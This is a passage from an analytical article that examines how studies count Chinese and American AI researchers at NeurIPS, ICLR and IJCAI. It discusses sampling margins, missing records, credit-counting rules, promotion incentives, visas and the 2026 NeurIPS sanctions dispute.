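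More accurate software would not solve the problem, because names don't show citizenship. People inherit a surname and usually keep it when they change nationality. Wang Wei from Wuhan, a cousin who has become an American citizen, and an unrelated Wang whose family has lived in Singapore for a century may have names that no program could tell apart. The labels used to train the programs don't record citizenship either. Ming and colleagues used the country of the author's institution as the "nationality" and removed people with institutions in several countries. A Chinese citizen who had published only from Stanford was therefore labeled American. The classifier learned where people with a given name tend to work, which can differ from both their citizenship and the country of their first degree.

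Wang's data includes 1,020 professors with a known bachelor's degree, all of Chinese descent. Only about 764 of them had a first degree from mainland China, so a count by descent is a third larger than a count by first degree. That difference doesn't account for any mistakes in identifying descent, which Wang judged by surname alone for some professors. Dunivin avoids the problem by recording Chinese names and Chinese institutions separately, and by stating that the classifier does not identify nationality, citizenship or location.

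### Students and headquarters

The table's workplace figures also have a problem, because they count graduate students as working where they study. That is sensible for measuring where research takes place but misleading for predicting which country will have these researchers in five years.

The 2018 data suggest how many people this affects. About 61 of the 69 authors whom MacroPolo looked up were from China, and nearly 60% of those, or about 36, had gone to graduate school in the United States. Only 14 of them had moved on to an employer other than their graduate school, 11 at American institutions and three at Chinese ones. MacroPolo gave this split a margin of 22 percentage points. The remaining 22 or so were presumably still students, apart from a few whom their own university had hired. If that is right, students made up more than half of the Chinese authors at American institutions.

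A doctoral student at the University of Texas told KrASIA that about 70% of the AI researchers around them stayed in the United States and 30% returned to China. This is one person's impression, but it can illustrate how students' later moves would change the shares. Suppose that 60% of the Chinese graduates working in the United States in 2025 were students, and that 30% of those students later went to China. China's share of this group of authors would rise from 41% to about 43%, and the American share would fall from 34% to about 32%. Students at Chinese universities who leave China after graduating would shift the shares in the opposite direction.

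Counting people by their employer's headquarters instead of where they work moves them between columns of the table, but not between rows. When Kaiming He was at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, a count by location would have put him in China and a count by headquarters in the United States. MacroPolo's 2018 study used headquarters for both companies and universities, so it would have counted a professor at New York University's Shanghai campus as working for an American institution.

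According to 凤凰网, Kaiming He now has tenure at MIT and also works for Google DeepMind. DeepMind's head office is in London, but its parent company is in California, so even a count by headquarters could assign that job to Britain or the United States, depending on whether it uses the laboratory or its owner.

Counting researchers by their employer's headquarters generally favors the United States, because American technology companies run large research laboratories abroad. It could narrow China's lead considerably. By location, China was 6.4 percentage points ahead in 2025, or about 660 people in the sample. Moving a Microsoft employee in Beijing to the American total narrows the gap by two, because China loses one person and the United States gains one. Moving a Google employee in London or Zurich narrows it by one. The two countries would tie if, for example, American employers accounted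 for 4% of the authors working in China and 13% of those working in third countries, and Chinese employers had nobody abroad. Those proportions are plausible. The Economist's count, apparently by organization, still put China about five points ahead, but it may have covered only lead authors.

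## How precise are the estimates?

Most of the NeurIPS shares that newspapers quote as single numbers come from a sample of authors, and another sample would have given slightly different shares. The margin of error measures how far off an estimate could be by chance alone. It is usually given at a 95% confidence level, which means that if researchers repeated the sampling many times and drew a range extending this far on either side of each estimate, about 95 in 100 ranges would contain the true share. The calculation assumes that every record is complete and correct, which is doubtful for the 2025 counts.

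### Authors come in groups

In MacroPolo's sample of 867 authors from the 2022 conference, 47% had a first degree from China. MacroPolo stated a margin of error of 7 percentage points either way. If the staff had drawn each author independently at random, the margin would have been 1.96 × √(0.47 × 0.53 ÷ 867), or about 3.3 points.

That figure matches a sample of 186 papers, not 867 authors. Putting 186 into the same formula gives 7.2 points, and correcting for the sample being 7% of all accepted papers lowers it to 6.9. For a margin of 7 points, the standard sample-size formula gives 183 papers for the 2022 conference and 173 for 2019. The staff drew 186 and 175, so they almost certainly planned the samples this way.

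The number of papers matters because co-authors tend to have similar backgrounds. Suppose a laboratory at Zhejiang University publishes a paper with five authors, all of whom took their first degrees in China. Randomly drawing that paper adds five Chinese graduates to the sample, while drawing one from a laboratory in Zurich instead may add none. Five authors from one paper therefore provide less information about the whole conference than five authors from five papers.

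Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, which for groups of equal size is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of authors per paper (4.66 in MacroPolo's sample) and ρ (rho) is how alike co-authors are. ρ is 0 if co-authors are no more alike than two authors picked at random from the conference, and 1 if co-authors always have the same background. Dividing the total number of authors in the sample by the design effect gives the number of independent authors who would provide the same precision. The margin of error grows by a factor of the square root of the design effect.

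| ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent authors | Margin for the 47% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 867 | ±3.3 |
| 0.25 | 1.92 | 453 | ±4.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.83 | 306 | ±5.6 |
| 0.75 | 3.75 | 232 | ±6.4 |
| 1 | 4.66 | 186 | ±7.2 |

MacroPolo's margin of 7 points is therefore close to the worst case, in which a second author from the same paper adds no information. The true margin for the country shares is probably somewhat smaller. Anyone with the author records could calculate ρ; the value of 0.5 used below is only an illustration. ρ is likely to be higher for workplace than for first degree, since co-authors often share a laboratory. The formula also assumes that every paper has the same number of authors, and a few papers with dozens of authors would widen the margin a little.

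### Which changes are larger than the margin?

An estimate of the change between two conferences has a wider margin of error than the estimate for either conference, because chance affects both. The margin for the change is the square root of the sum of the squares of the two margins. For China's share of first degrees, with ρ at 0.5, the margins are 5.3 points in 2019 and 5.6 in 2022, so the margin for the change is 7.7 points.

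| Share of authors | 2019 | 2022 | Change | Margin, ρ = 0 | Margin, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% | +18 | ±4.8 | ±7.7 |
| First degree in the US | 20% | 18% | −2 | ±4.0 | ±6.4 |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% | +17 | ±3.8 | ±6.2 |
| Working in the US | 59% | 42% | −17 | ±5.0 | ±8.0 |

China's rise from 29% to 47% is far too large to be due to chance. Even if co-authors always had identical backgrounds, the margin of error would be about 10 points, and the rise is 18. The share of authors with American first degrees fell from 20% to 18%. That change is well within the margin even if every author were an independent draw, so the two samples do not show whether the true share fell, rose or stayed the same. By 2025 the American share was 12% or 13%, depending on the study, and this drop of seven or eight points since 2019 exceeds the margin of about five.

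The same arithmetic applies to the gap between two countries in a single year. The American lead by workplace in 2022 was 14 points, with a margin of error of about 9 points if ρ is 0.5. The Economist's figures for 2025, 37% in Chinese organizations and 32% in American ones, are five points apart. If they come from its sample of 600 papers, the margin of error on that gap is also about five points, so chance could just about explain China's lead. If they count one lead author for nearly every paper at the conference, as its chart suggests, sampling error hardly matters.

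Results for small groups are much less precise, although MacroPolo mentioned only a "marginal decrease" in confidence and a larger margin of error for subgroups. It reported that a fifth of the researchers with Indian first degrees worked in India in 2022, up from almost none in 2019. If 40 of the 867 authors had Indian first degrees, a fifth would be eight people. The margin of error would be 12 points either way before any allowance for co-authors, so the true share could be between just under a tenth and about a third.

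The estimate of China's retention rate is more precise, because about 400 authors in the 2022 sample had Chinese first degrees. The margin of error on the 57% reported for that year is about 5 points if the authors are independent and 8 with the design effect above. The 12-point rise to 69% in 2025 is larger than either margin. The Economist, using a different sample for 2025, found nearly the same rise, from 58% to 68%.

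### Why do two counts of the same conference differ?

For the 2025 conference, The Economist found that 51% of authors had a first degree from China, while the Carnegie Endowment study found 57%. The Economist's sample of almost 4,000 authors has a margin of error of about 1.5 points if authors are independent, 3 if the correlation between co-authors (ρ) is 0.5, and 4 if it is 1. The Carnegie figure's margin is below one point if the 10,280 people it covers can be treated as a random sample. Even the widest margins combine to only a little over 4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the six-point gap.

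The two studies differ in several known ways. The Economist drew papers at random and searched for their authors' education, while Ma and Yang used AI tools, with human checks, to process career histories from OpenReview profiles. Comparing the two datasets author by author would show which differences matter. Without that comparison, the best available test is whether each difference is large enough, and in the right direction, to move the share by six points.

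**Eligible papers.** The Carnegie total includes 533 papers from outside the main track. Of these, 40 are position papers, and the other 493 almost certainly come from the datasets and benchmarks track. NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025) reports that the track received 1,995 submissions in 2025 and had an acceptance rate of 25.3% the year before. The same rate in 2025 would have produced about 505 papers, close to the 493 above.

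Sampling only the main track, as The Economist may have done, cannot explain the gap. The Economist described the conference as accepting about a quarter of more than 21,000 submissions, which suggests it counted only that track. But papers outside the main track are 9% of the total, and about 117% of their authors would need Chinese first degrees to raise the Chinese share from 51% to 57%. If those papers had twice as many authors as the others, 87% of their authors would still need Chinese first degrees.

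**Hong Kong.** The treatment of Hong Kong probably doesn't explain why The Economist's share for China is six points lower than MacroPolo's. MacroPolo counted Hong Kong as part of China, and The Economist probably did too. Its chart of researchers by country includes places with a single researcher, such as Armenia and Kenya, but has no entry for Hong Kong, whose universities regularly contribute to NeurIPS. Taiwan has no entry either, but including it in China would have raised the Chinese share. Hong Kong's universities also produce too few researchers to explain the gap. Tsinghua University's graduates made up 4% of the researchers in The Economist's sample, and Hong Kong's universities would need to have produced one and a half times as many.

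**Automated coding.** Both teams used AI to code their data, which could have introduced mistakes. NTU can stand for Nanyang Technological University in Singapore or National Taiwan University, and there is a Northeastern University in both Boston and Shenyang. But random mistakes would have little effect on a share so close to half. If a program misclassified one in ten Chinese graduates and one in ten of everybody else, a true share of 51% would come out as 50.8%.

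The mistakes would have to be mostly in one direction. About 12% of the authors without a Chinese first degree would need to be misclassified as Chinese graduates in the Carnegie data, or about 11% of the Chinese graduates in The Economist's sample would need to be misclassified as something else. A program might make such mistakes if it guessed a missing bachelor's degree from a master's degree or a name. There is no evidence that either team's program did this, and the human checks should have caught errors on that scale.

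**Papers or people.** The Economist's sample has nearly 6.7 authors per paper, but the Carnegie total of 25,677 authors for 5,823 papers gives 4.4. This is probably because the Carnegie total includes each person only once, however many papers they wrote. If so, the average author had about 1.5 papers at the conference. A sample of papers is more likely to include people who wrote several, whereas Ma and Yang started from individual profiles.

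This could produce the whole gap if Chinese graduates averaged about 1.35 papers each and everyone else about 1.7. That is possible, because Chinese authors may include more students, and a count of people gives full weight to a student with only one paper. But Chinese laboratories also have professors with ten papers, and neither study reports the number of papers per author by country.

### Missing records

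The remaining explanation is that the two studies missed different people. The 60% of authors whom Ma and Yang did not trace had OpenReview profiles, since NeurIPS (2025) required every author to have one, but presumably many of these profiles didn't list a bachelor's degree or some other detail.

The shares shift if authors from different countries fill in their profiles with different care. The table shows this for 1,000 imaginary authors whose first degrees match The Economist's results, using invented completion rates.

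| First degree | All authors | With full history | Authors traced | Share of all | Share of traced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 510 | 45% | 230 | 51% | 57% |
| United States | 120 | 44% | 53 | 12% | 13% |
| Elsewhere | 370 | 32% | 118 | 37% | 29% |
| Total | 1,000 | 40% | 401 | 100% | 100% |

The traced authors would have almost exactly the shares in the Carnegie study, even though nobody had entered anything false.

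The Economist could equally be the one with missing data. Suppose the Carnegie shares are right, but the journalists could not find first degrees for 11% of the authors in their sample and still counted them in the total. The Chinese share would fall from 57% to 51% and the American share from 13% to 12%, which are the numbers The Economist published. The authors without a known degree would be counted under other countries, whose combined share would rise from 30% to 37%. This fits The Economist's 2019 figures, which are 29% for China, 20% for the United States and 51% for "other", with no separate group for unknown degrees.

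Both explanations also fit the figures on where Chinese graduates work. The studies differ on how many authors are Chinese graduates, but in each, 68% or 69% of those graduates work in China. Losing people from the data for reasons unrelated to where they work would change the first figure but not the second. The direction of the error is still unclear, and both kinds of loss could have occurred.

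MacroPolo's methodology for the 2022 conference includes no rule for authors whose degrees the staff could not find, and no count of them, so the same doubt applies to its 47%. Even a few such authors can change the share. In a sample of 100 with 45 known Chinese graduates and 10 unknowns, China's share is 45% if the unknowns stay in the total and 50% if they are excluded.

About 5,900 of the 25,677 authors in the Carnegie data, or 23%, have a known first degree from China, and about 4,400, or 17%, have a known first degree from elsewhere. Without any assumption about the untraced authors, the true share with Chinese first degrees could be anything from 23% to 83%, though in practice the other count rules out the extremes. If 51% is right for the whole conference, then 47% of the untraced authors had Chinese first degrees, compared with 57% of the traced ones. A ten-point difference between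 people with complete and incomplete profiles is plausible.

China leads the United States by about 40 points in both counts, so the choice between them does not affect the ranking, but it does affect the recent trend. From MacroPolo's 47% in 2022, China's share of first degrees rose by 4 points in The Economist's count and by 10 in the other. With ρ at 0.5, the margin for either change is about 6 points, so the 4-point rise could be due to chance, but the 10-point rise is outside the margin. The Economist's method is closer to MacroPolo's, because both sampled papers and then searched for the authors. Its 51% is therefore probably the safer figure to compare with the earlier editions, which leaves it uncertain whether China's share by origin rose at all after 2022.

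### Two baselines for 2022

A further problem with the workplace shares is that there are two versions of the 2022 starting point. Sheehan and Zhuang report MacroPolo's 2022 shares as 42% for the United States and 28% for China, while Ma and Yang use 46.4% and 27.1%, according to the decimal figures in The Information. Ma and Yang's 2022 figure for Chinese first degrees also seems to differ from MacroPolo's, at 46% rather than 47%, but rounding could explain that.

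The American share rose by more than four points between the two versions, which is too much to be explained by rounding. Sampling error can't explain it either if both versions describe the same 867 people. The change amounts to moving about 38 people into the American total, about 8 from China's and 30 from other countries'. Counting Hong Kong separately from China would not explain the increase, because it would add nobody to the American total.

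A switch from physical location to employer's headquarters would fit the numbers, and it may have happened without a deliberate decision. If a profile names an employer but not a city, a program that assigns countries would tend to use the head office. The switch is only an inference from the numbers, however, and any change of baseline would be surprising because Ma and Yang write that they "held to the same methodology" as the previous editions.

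The trend to 2025 looks different from each starting point:

| | MacroPolo's 2022 shares | Carnegie's 2022 shares |
|---|---|---|
| US share, 2022 to 2025 | 42% to 34.2% (−7.8) | 46.4% to 34.2% (−12.2) |
| China's share, 2022 to 2025 | 28% to 40.6% (+12.6) | 27.1% to 40.6% (+13.5) |
| US lead in 2022 | 14 points | 19.3 points |
| China's lead in 2025 | 6.4 points | 6.4 points |
| Total swing toward China | 20.4 points | 25.7 points |

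The new baseline makes the swing about a quarter larger and the American decline more than 50% larger, but it hardly changes China's gain. The steeper American decline is correct if Ma and Yang counted both years by headquarters. If they counted 2022 by headquarters and 2025 by location, part of the steeper decline comes from the switch, and the change from 42% is the fairer measure.

The choice of 2022 baseline also affects the apparent pace of the American decline. MacroPolo's 59% for 2019 appears to be a headquarters figure. If the 46.4% is one too, the American share fell at a nearly steady rate, by about 13 points between 2019 and 2022 and 12 between 2022 and 2025. With the original 42%, the decline slowed from 17 points in the first period to 8 in the second.

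## Would another conference or cut-off change the ranking?

Even a perfect record of NeurIPS authors would cover only one conference and the people whose papers it accepted. The United States does better with a stricter cut-off. Counts at other conferences mostly put China ahead, although one way of dividing credit for papers produces a tie.

### A stricter cut-off

MacroPolo's 2022 results for the 955 authors of oral papers look quite different from its results for all authors:

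| NeurIPS 2022 | All authors | Authors of oral papers |
|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 47% | 26% |
| First degree in the US | 18% | 28% |
| Working in China | 28% | 12%* |
| Working in the US | 42% | 57%* |

*Second-hand figures.

MIT Technology Review's *Four things you need to know about China's AI talent pool* (2024) gives the shares of oral-paper authors by country of first degree. The American lead of two percentage points amounts to about 19 of the 955 people, or roughly the number who write four papers. A slightly different selection of papers for oral presentation could therefore have put China ahead.

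The workplace figures are less certain. In its written findings, MacroPolo called the United States "far and away the leading destination" for this group but gave no number. The 57% for the United States comes from a secondary summary, EA Crux Project's *AI Talent Concentration*. The commonly quoted 12% for China fits MacroPolo's description but is the least certain number in the table. If it is right, fewer than half of the oral authors with Chinese first degrees worked in China, compared with 57% of all authors with such degrees.

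China's share of the oral authors grew quickly, from 9% in 2018, when MacroPolo counted 10 Chinese researchers among 113, to about 10% in 2019 and 26% in 2022. However, the cut-off for oral presentations was looser in 2022 than in 2019. MacroPolo gives the 2019 acceptance rate as 0.5%, which means 30-odd papers, while the 190 oral papers of 2022 were 1.8% of submissions. If China's share is smaller at stricter cut-offs, the looser cut-off would have raised it even if Chinese research had not improved. Some of the rise is probably real, since China's share of all authors also went up.

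Neither The Economist's published results for the 2025 conference nor the key findings of the Carnegie Endowment study include a separate count of oral authors. 凤凰网 claimed in its headline that the strongest papers also all come from China, but the article supports this only with the story of Kaiming He's decade-old paper on residual learning. A new count would also be hard to compare with the old one, because NeurIPS had 87 oral presentations in 2025, about 0.4% of submissions. That rate is far lower than in 2022 and closer to the 2019 rate.

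The nearest recent evidence covers where authors work, not where they studied. *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026), by AI World, a data project affiliated with a European think tank, analyzed the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Chinese institutions accounted for about 40% of author affiliations on poster papers and 30% on oral papers, while American institutions accounted for about 30% of those on poster papers and 40% on oral papers. AI World says this was consistent with its findings for NeurIPS 2025, although it took affiliations from OpenReview profiles for that conference and from the papers themselves for ICLR.

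By workplace, then, China leads among all authors, and the United States leads among those whose papers the organizers liked best. Prizes would be an even stricter cut-off, but there are too few to rank countries. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) notes that the leaders of the three best papers at NeurIPS 2025 came from Alibaba's Qwen team, Princeton and the University of Washington. At ICLR 2026, two of the three papers that received awards or an honorable mention came from American institutions and one from a European group.

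It is unclear why Chinese institutions do worse at the top. Their papers may be solid but less original on average, perhaps because many of the authors are students in young research groups. Reputation could also matter, since the senior chairs at NeurIPS can see authors' names and may be more willing to choose a paper for a talk if it comes from a laboratory they know.

### What does "top 20%" mean?

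MacroPolo counts NeurIPS authors as the top 20% or so of AI researchers, a figure based on the conference's acceptance rate. That rate is the share of papers accepted, which can differ from the share of submitting researchers who had a paper accepted. If every paper had a 24.5% chance of acceptance, the rate in 2025, a student with one submission would have a 24.5% chance of counting as top-tier. A professor named on five submissions would have a chance of about 75%, assuming the decisions were independent, even if those papers were no better than the student's. If everyone submitted five papers, about three-quarters of the researchers would be classed as the "top 20%".

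The label for oral papers has the same problem. AITHYRA (2026), a research institute of the Austrian Academy of Sciences, described its oral papers at ICLR 2026 as in the "top 1.2%". AI World wrote that only 4% of papers are selected as orals. Both figures are about right, but they are shares of papers, not of researchers. The oral papers, a little over 200 in total, were about 4% of the papers ICLR accepted and just over 1% of those it received.

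The percentages have also stayed almost the same while the conference has grown enormously:

| NeurIPS main track | Submitted | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 6,614 | 1,428 | 21.6% |
| 2022 | 10,411 | 2,671 | 25.7% |
| 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.5% |

Submissions rose by 38% in the last year, according to KrASIA. A cut-off that let through only as many papers as in 2019 would have accepted 6.6% of submissions in 2025. Today's authors are as select a group as those of 2019 if the number of good researchers has quadrupled since then, but not if it has only doubled.

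In either case, most of the authors are new. MacroPolo's sample had 3.9 authors per paper in 2019, which implies at most about 5,500 authors across the whole conference. Carnegie counted 25,677 in 2025, so even if everyone from 2019 had published again, nearly four in five would have been new. Changes in the countries' shares therefore mostly reflect who has joined, and a country that trained many machine learning students after 2019 would gain share even if it attracted no established researchers.

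### Who gets the credit for a paper?

Imagine a paper with five authors. The first works at Stanford, the next three at Tsinghua, and the last at Zhejiang University. Each of these counting rules is in use somewhere:

| Rule | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| First author only | 1 | 0 |
| Every author | 1 | 4 |
| Any author (one point per country) | 1 | 1 |
| One point per institution | 1 | 2 |
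| Fractional, divided among authors | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Fractional, divided among institutions | 0.33 | 0.67 |

If the Stanford author and one of the Tsinghua authors swapped places, the first row would reverse and the others would stay the same.

In machine learning, the first author is usually the person who did most of the work, often a doctoral student. Counting only first authors counts each paper once but leaves out the professor who ran the project. Counting every author favors countries with large teams. Counting a paper in full for each country with at least one author on it favors countries that collaborate abroad, and the shares add up to more than 100%. Fractional counting, which divides each paper among its authors, keeps the total at 100% but assumes that everyone contributed equally.

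For NeurIPS 2025, counting first authors rather than all authors barely changes the comparison between the two countries. The Economist's chart, which apparently counts lead authors, shows 2,152 for China and 1,810 for America, a 19% difference. China's share is also 19% larger than America's in the Carnegie study, which counts all traced authors.

The choice affects the ranking of institutions more. Carnegie put Peking University first and Tsinghua second. AI World counted each institution named on a paper and put Tsinghua first, with Google second and Peking University third, according to KrASIA.

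### The count that reached half

In May 2026, a chart of the about 5,000 papers at ICLR spread widely on social media. Dmytro Lopushanskyy, a Ukrainian computer scientist at Seattle Children's Hospital, had taken the affiliations from the papers. According to the South China Morning Post's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’*, mainland China had about 44% of the total among the 50 leading institutions, the United States about 32%, and Hong Kong 7.7%. Some users said mainland China and Hong Kong together would have more than half of all the papers at the conference.

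The sum of 51.7% is correct, and counting Hong Kong as part of China would be consistent with MacroPolo's rule. But the figure is a share of the points in the chart, which covered only 50 institutions, and not a share of all papers. Each institution received a full point for every paper on which it appeared, so a paper by Tsinghua, Zhejiang and Stanford added two points for China and one for the United States.

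Lopushanskyy also divided the credit for each paper among the institutions involved. Mainland China then had 28.1% and the United States 28.3%, a difference of about 11 papers. This ranking depends on whether Hong Kong is counted with the mainland too. Hong Kong's universities would need only 0.3% of the credit to put China ahead, and they almost certainly have more.

Fractional counting is probably not the only reason a 12-point lead became a tie. The 28% shares seem to cover all institutions, not just the top 50, and leaving out smaller institutions may have lowered the American share more than the Chinese one if American research is spread over more universities. Lopushanskyy's data also label many affiliations as "Other" because, as Sallan (2026) noted in *Countries Contributing to ICLR 2025*, some papers give only an address such as "Department of Computer Science". If these affiliations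 are more often Chinese than American, China's true share is higher than the American one.

Sallan tried to avoid this problem by using Scopus, a commercial publication database that often records authors' countries. Counting each paper once for every country with an author on it put the United States first and China second at the 2025 conference. However, Scopus had only 504 of the conference's papers, about a tenth as many as ICLR accepted the following year, and nothing suggests that they are a random selection. Those 504 papers produced 780 counts, so the countries' shares would add up to 155%.

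### A conference with a larger Chinese share

China's share is much higher at IJCAI, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. It covers older branches of the field, such as planning and logic, as well as machine learning. 雷峰网's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, a Chinese technology site's report on the August 2026 meeting in Bremen, describes the figures that the program chair presented at the closing ceremony. Depending on what one counts, China's share could be any of these:

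- Over 60% of submissions, with more than 4,000 papers.
- About 55% of accepted papers. The chair gave 541 papers for China, and the figures by subject imply a total of about 990.
- 26% of registered participants, with 669 people, two more than Germany.

Reviewers accepted 13.3% of the Chinese submissions, while the totals imply a rate of about 17% or more for the rest of the world. The chair warned against reading much into the high rates of small countries such as Austria (32.8%), where one or two papers make a difference, but China's rate is based on 4,000 papers. Selection therefore lowered China's share here too, though not nearly enough to remove its lead.

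Comparable counts by country from 2025 and 2026 are scarce for the other large conferences, including ICML (similar to NeurIPS and ICLR), CVPR (computer vision), ACL (language) and AAAI (the whole field). Assuming that they resemble NeurIPS would be risky, because countries can specialize in different subjects. China's share of accepted papers at IJCAI is well above its 41% share of authors at NeurIPS, even allowing for the difference between counting papers and counting people. The data needed for further counts are often public. For example, Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 authorship* table lists each paper's authors, affiliations and countries.

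### Promotion rules

A country's share of authors at a conference depends on how many good researchers it has and how much they want to publish there. The China Computer Federation (CCF), a professional body that sorts conferences into classes A, B and C, strongly influences where researchers in China want to publish. Universities use these classes in promotions and performance reviews, according to 雷峰网.

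A small difference in motivation could produce China's lead by workplace. If researchers in China were 19% more likely to publish at NeurIPS than equally able researchers in the United States, the two countries could have the same number of able researchers and still produce the Carnegie result. China's lead by first degree, 4.4 to 1, is too large to explain this way.

The CCF recently moved IJCAI from class A to class B, which offers a rough test of how strong the incentive is. Chinese researchers still submitted more than 4,000 papers, and 雷峰网 concluded that people may have overestimated the influence of the classes. This evidence is weak because the article gives no Chinese total for the previous year, some authors may have started their papers before they knew of the change, and a class B paper may still help with a promotion.

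Fees seem to have had a clearer effect. IJCAI charged $100 for each additional paper if an author's name was on more than one, and used the money to pay reviewers. The share of submissions whose authors had no other paper at the conference rose from 25% to 40%. In earlier years it was not unusual for a leading researcher to have eight or more papers accepted, but in 2026 no corresponding author had more than four. Such a fee affects counts of papers more than counts of people, and it could shift a country's share of papers even if the quality of its researchers didn't change.

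### Visas and venues

People who registered from China made up 26% of IJCAI participants, but that figure overstates how many attended. A reporter from 雷峰网 saw far fewer Chinese participants in Bremen than it suggested. Bo An, a senior organizer, said the German consulate in Guangzhou had refused many of the visa applications.

Refusals like these do not directly affect the NeurIPS studies, which count authors whether or not they travel. They would affect a count of attendees, so City AM's description of the authors in The Economist's study as "presenting researchers" could mislead, since most of a paper's authors do not present it.

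Visas could still influence where people submit over time, because a student who expects a refusal may prefer a conference closer to home. Organizers have responded by holding events in several countries. NeurIPS 2025 took place in San Diego, with satellite meetings in places including Mexico City and Copenhagen. The 2026 main meeting is in Sydney, with satellites in Atlanta and Paris. IJCAI will meet in Kyoto in 2027, and its organizers are considering program changes that would help more Chinese researchers take part. If such changes attract more Chinese submissions, China's share of authors will rise even if no researchers have changed jobs.

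### The dispute over sanctions

A rule about who may submit could change the ranking more suddenly. In March 2026, the NeurIPS 2026 handbook linked to a US government search tool for sanctions and appeared to exclude every institution listed in it. The tool's database contains dozens of Chinese entities, including the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* also lists Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC among the affected companies.

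The reaction in China was swift. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that senior researchers were resigning from roles at the conference and the CCF was urging people to disengage unless NeurIPS changed the rule. The China Association for Science and Technology, the country's largest federation of scientists, announced a boycott. It accused the organizers of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges" (Tang, 2026, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*).

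NeurIPS reversed course four days after the apparent ban became public. It said on its website that the tool covered far more restrictions than the conference had to follow. It blamed a miscommunication between its foundation and its legal team, apologized, and said it had never intended to go beyond its legal obligations. The organizers also replaced the link and reworded the policy, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*.

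The current rule, in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, is much narrower. It excludes "Specially Designated Nationals" (people and organizations with whom US law forbids Americans to do business) and anyone NeurIPS reasonably believes to represent or be affiliated with them. NeurIPS accepts submissions from institutions that the US government lists as "Non-SDN", which face milder restrictions. This presumably lets in most of the Chinese companies that the first version seemed to bar.

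But the fallout continued after the reversal. The Wire China reported that the two Chinese bodies had withdrawn funding for scientists who wanted to attend, and that some Chinese scientists had declined invitations to help oversee the reviews. A boycott of submissions would remove people from the list of authors, and a decision by the CCF to lower the conference's class might too, but a loss of travel money would not. The reversal came before the usual May deadline, so authors had time to change their minds.

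Given the 2025 shares, a boycott would have to keep away about 16% of the authors working in China to erase the country's lead by workplace. The same boycott would reduce the share of authors with Chinese first degrees only from 57% to about 55%.

Researchers who avoided NeurIPS could send their papers to ICLR or ICML instead. If China's share falls at NeurIPS 2026 but holds steady at those conferences, authors probably chose another venue, and it would be wrong to conclude that China had lost talent.

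## What do wider headcounts and laboratory staff lists show?

Researchers who switched from NeurIPS to another conference would be missing from the studies described so far, but a count that covers AI papers in any venue would still include them. Two recent headcounts of this kind disagree about which country leads. According to 凤凰网, the research data company Digital Science counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States. *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (Zhang, 2025) reports on a study by the Chinese company Dongbi Data and an office of the UN Industrial Development Organization, which found 52,000 researchers in China and over 63,000 in the United States.

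The two counts have nearly identical totals for China but differ on the United States, where Dongbi's total is four and a half times as large as Digital Science's. As a result, China leads by 3.6 to 1 in Digital Science's count and trails by about 17% in Dongbi's.

### Who is an active AI researcher?

Digital Science takes its figures from Dimensions, its database of publications, grants and patents. The company announced an earlier count in *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025), which put the number of active AI researchers in China at 30,000 but did not define "active" or "AI". Sixteen months later, 凤凰网 published the figure of 51,000 without explaining how Digital Science arrived at it.

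Real growth could account for some of that 70% increase, but probably not all of it. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, reports that AI publications worldwide rose by 6.3% in 2024. Digital Science may have widened its definition of AI or loosened its criteria for counting someone as active between the two counts.

Definitions of AI differ a great deal. For 2024, Dongbi counted 14,786 AI papers, Digital Science about 60,000 and Stanford HAI about 258,000. Dongbi chose its papers with a proprietary system meant to identify high-quality work. This selection probably helped the United States, which also does better among the most selectively chosen papers at NeurIPS and ICLR.

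The two headcounts also seem to cover different periods. Dongbi's total probably includes everyone who wrote at least one of its selected papers between 2015 and 2024. Zhang writes that China's AI research workforce grew from under 10,000 to 52,000 over those years, which sounds like an annual count. But to reach 52,000 in 2024 alone, even if half of Dongbi's papers that year had come from China, each Chinese paper would have needed seven Chinese authors who appeared on no other. NeurIPS 2025 had only 4.4 distinct authors per paper, counting all countries. Over the decade, Dongbi's totals give a plausible 1.6 people for each of China's 31,694 papers and 1.8 for each of the 35,117 American papers.

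A running total favors the country that had more researchers at the start. Someone who published at Stanford in 2017 and left for a hedge fund in 2019 would still be in Dongbi's American total. Digital Science would have dropped this person if "active" means having published recently.

Dongbi may also count some people in the country where their employer has its headquarters. Zhang lists Microsoft's 2,461 researchers among those in the United States, but also reports that the company's 714 researchers in China make up 29% of its global total. That percentage gives a global total of about 2,460, so the 2,461 must include the staff in China. If Dongbi counts Microsoft the same way in its national totals, those 714 people make up only about 1% of the American total.

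Digital Science's American total looks too low. If the Carnegie Endowment's shares of authors working in each country hold for all NeurIPS 2025 authors, about 8,800 worked in the United States and 10,400 in China. These authors would make up 63% of the active researchers Digital Science counts in the United States, but only 20% of those it counts in China. It is hard to believe that three in five researchers in the United States had a paper at one conference in one year, though they may well concentrate more on the leading conferences than those in China do.

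One possible reason is that "active" means having published several papers, which would exclude many NeurIPS authors. Missing addresses are another. In OpenAlex, the database that Stanford HAI uses, 39% of AI publications from 2024 had no known country, and Stanford HAI notes that other databases have gaps too. If American papers are more likely to lack an address, the American total will be too low.

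Students also account for part of China's lead in Digital Science's count. The Economist, citing the company, reported that students made up 47% of China's active AI researchers and about 30% of those in the West. Taking them out of the newer totals would reduce China's lead from 3.6 to 1 to about 2.8 to 1. Even with students included, the United States would have slightly more active researchers per million people, about 41 compared with 36 in China.

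### A count that leaves out China

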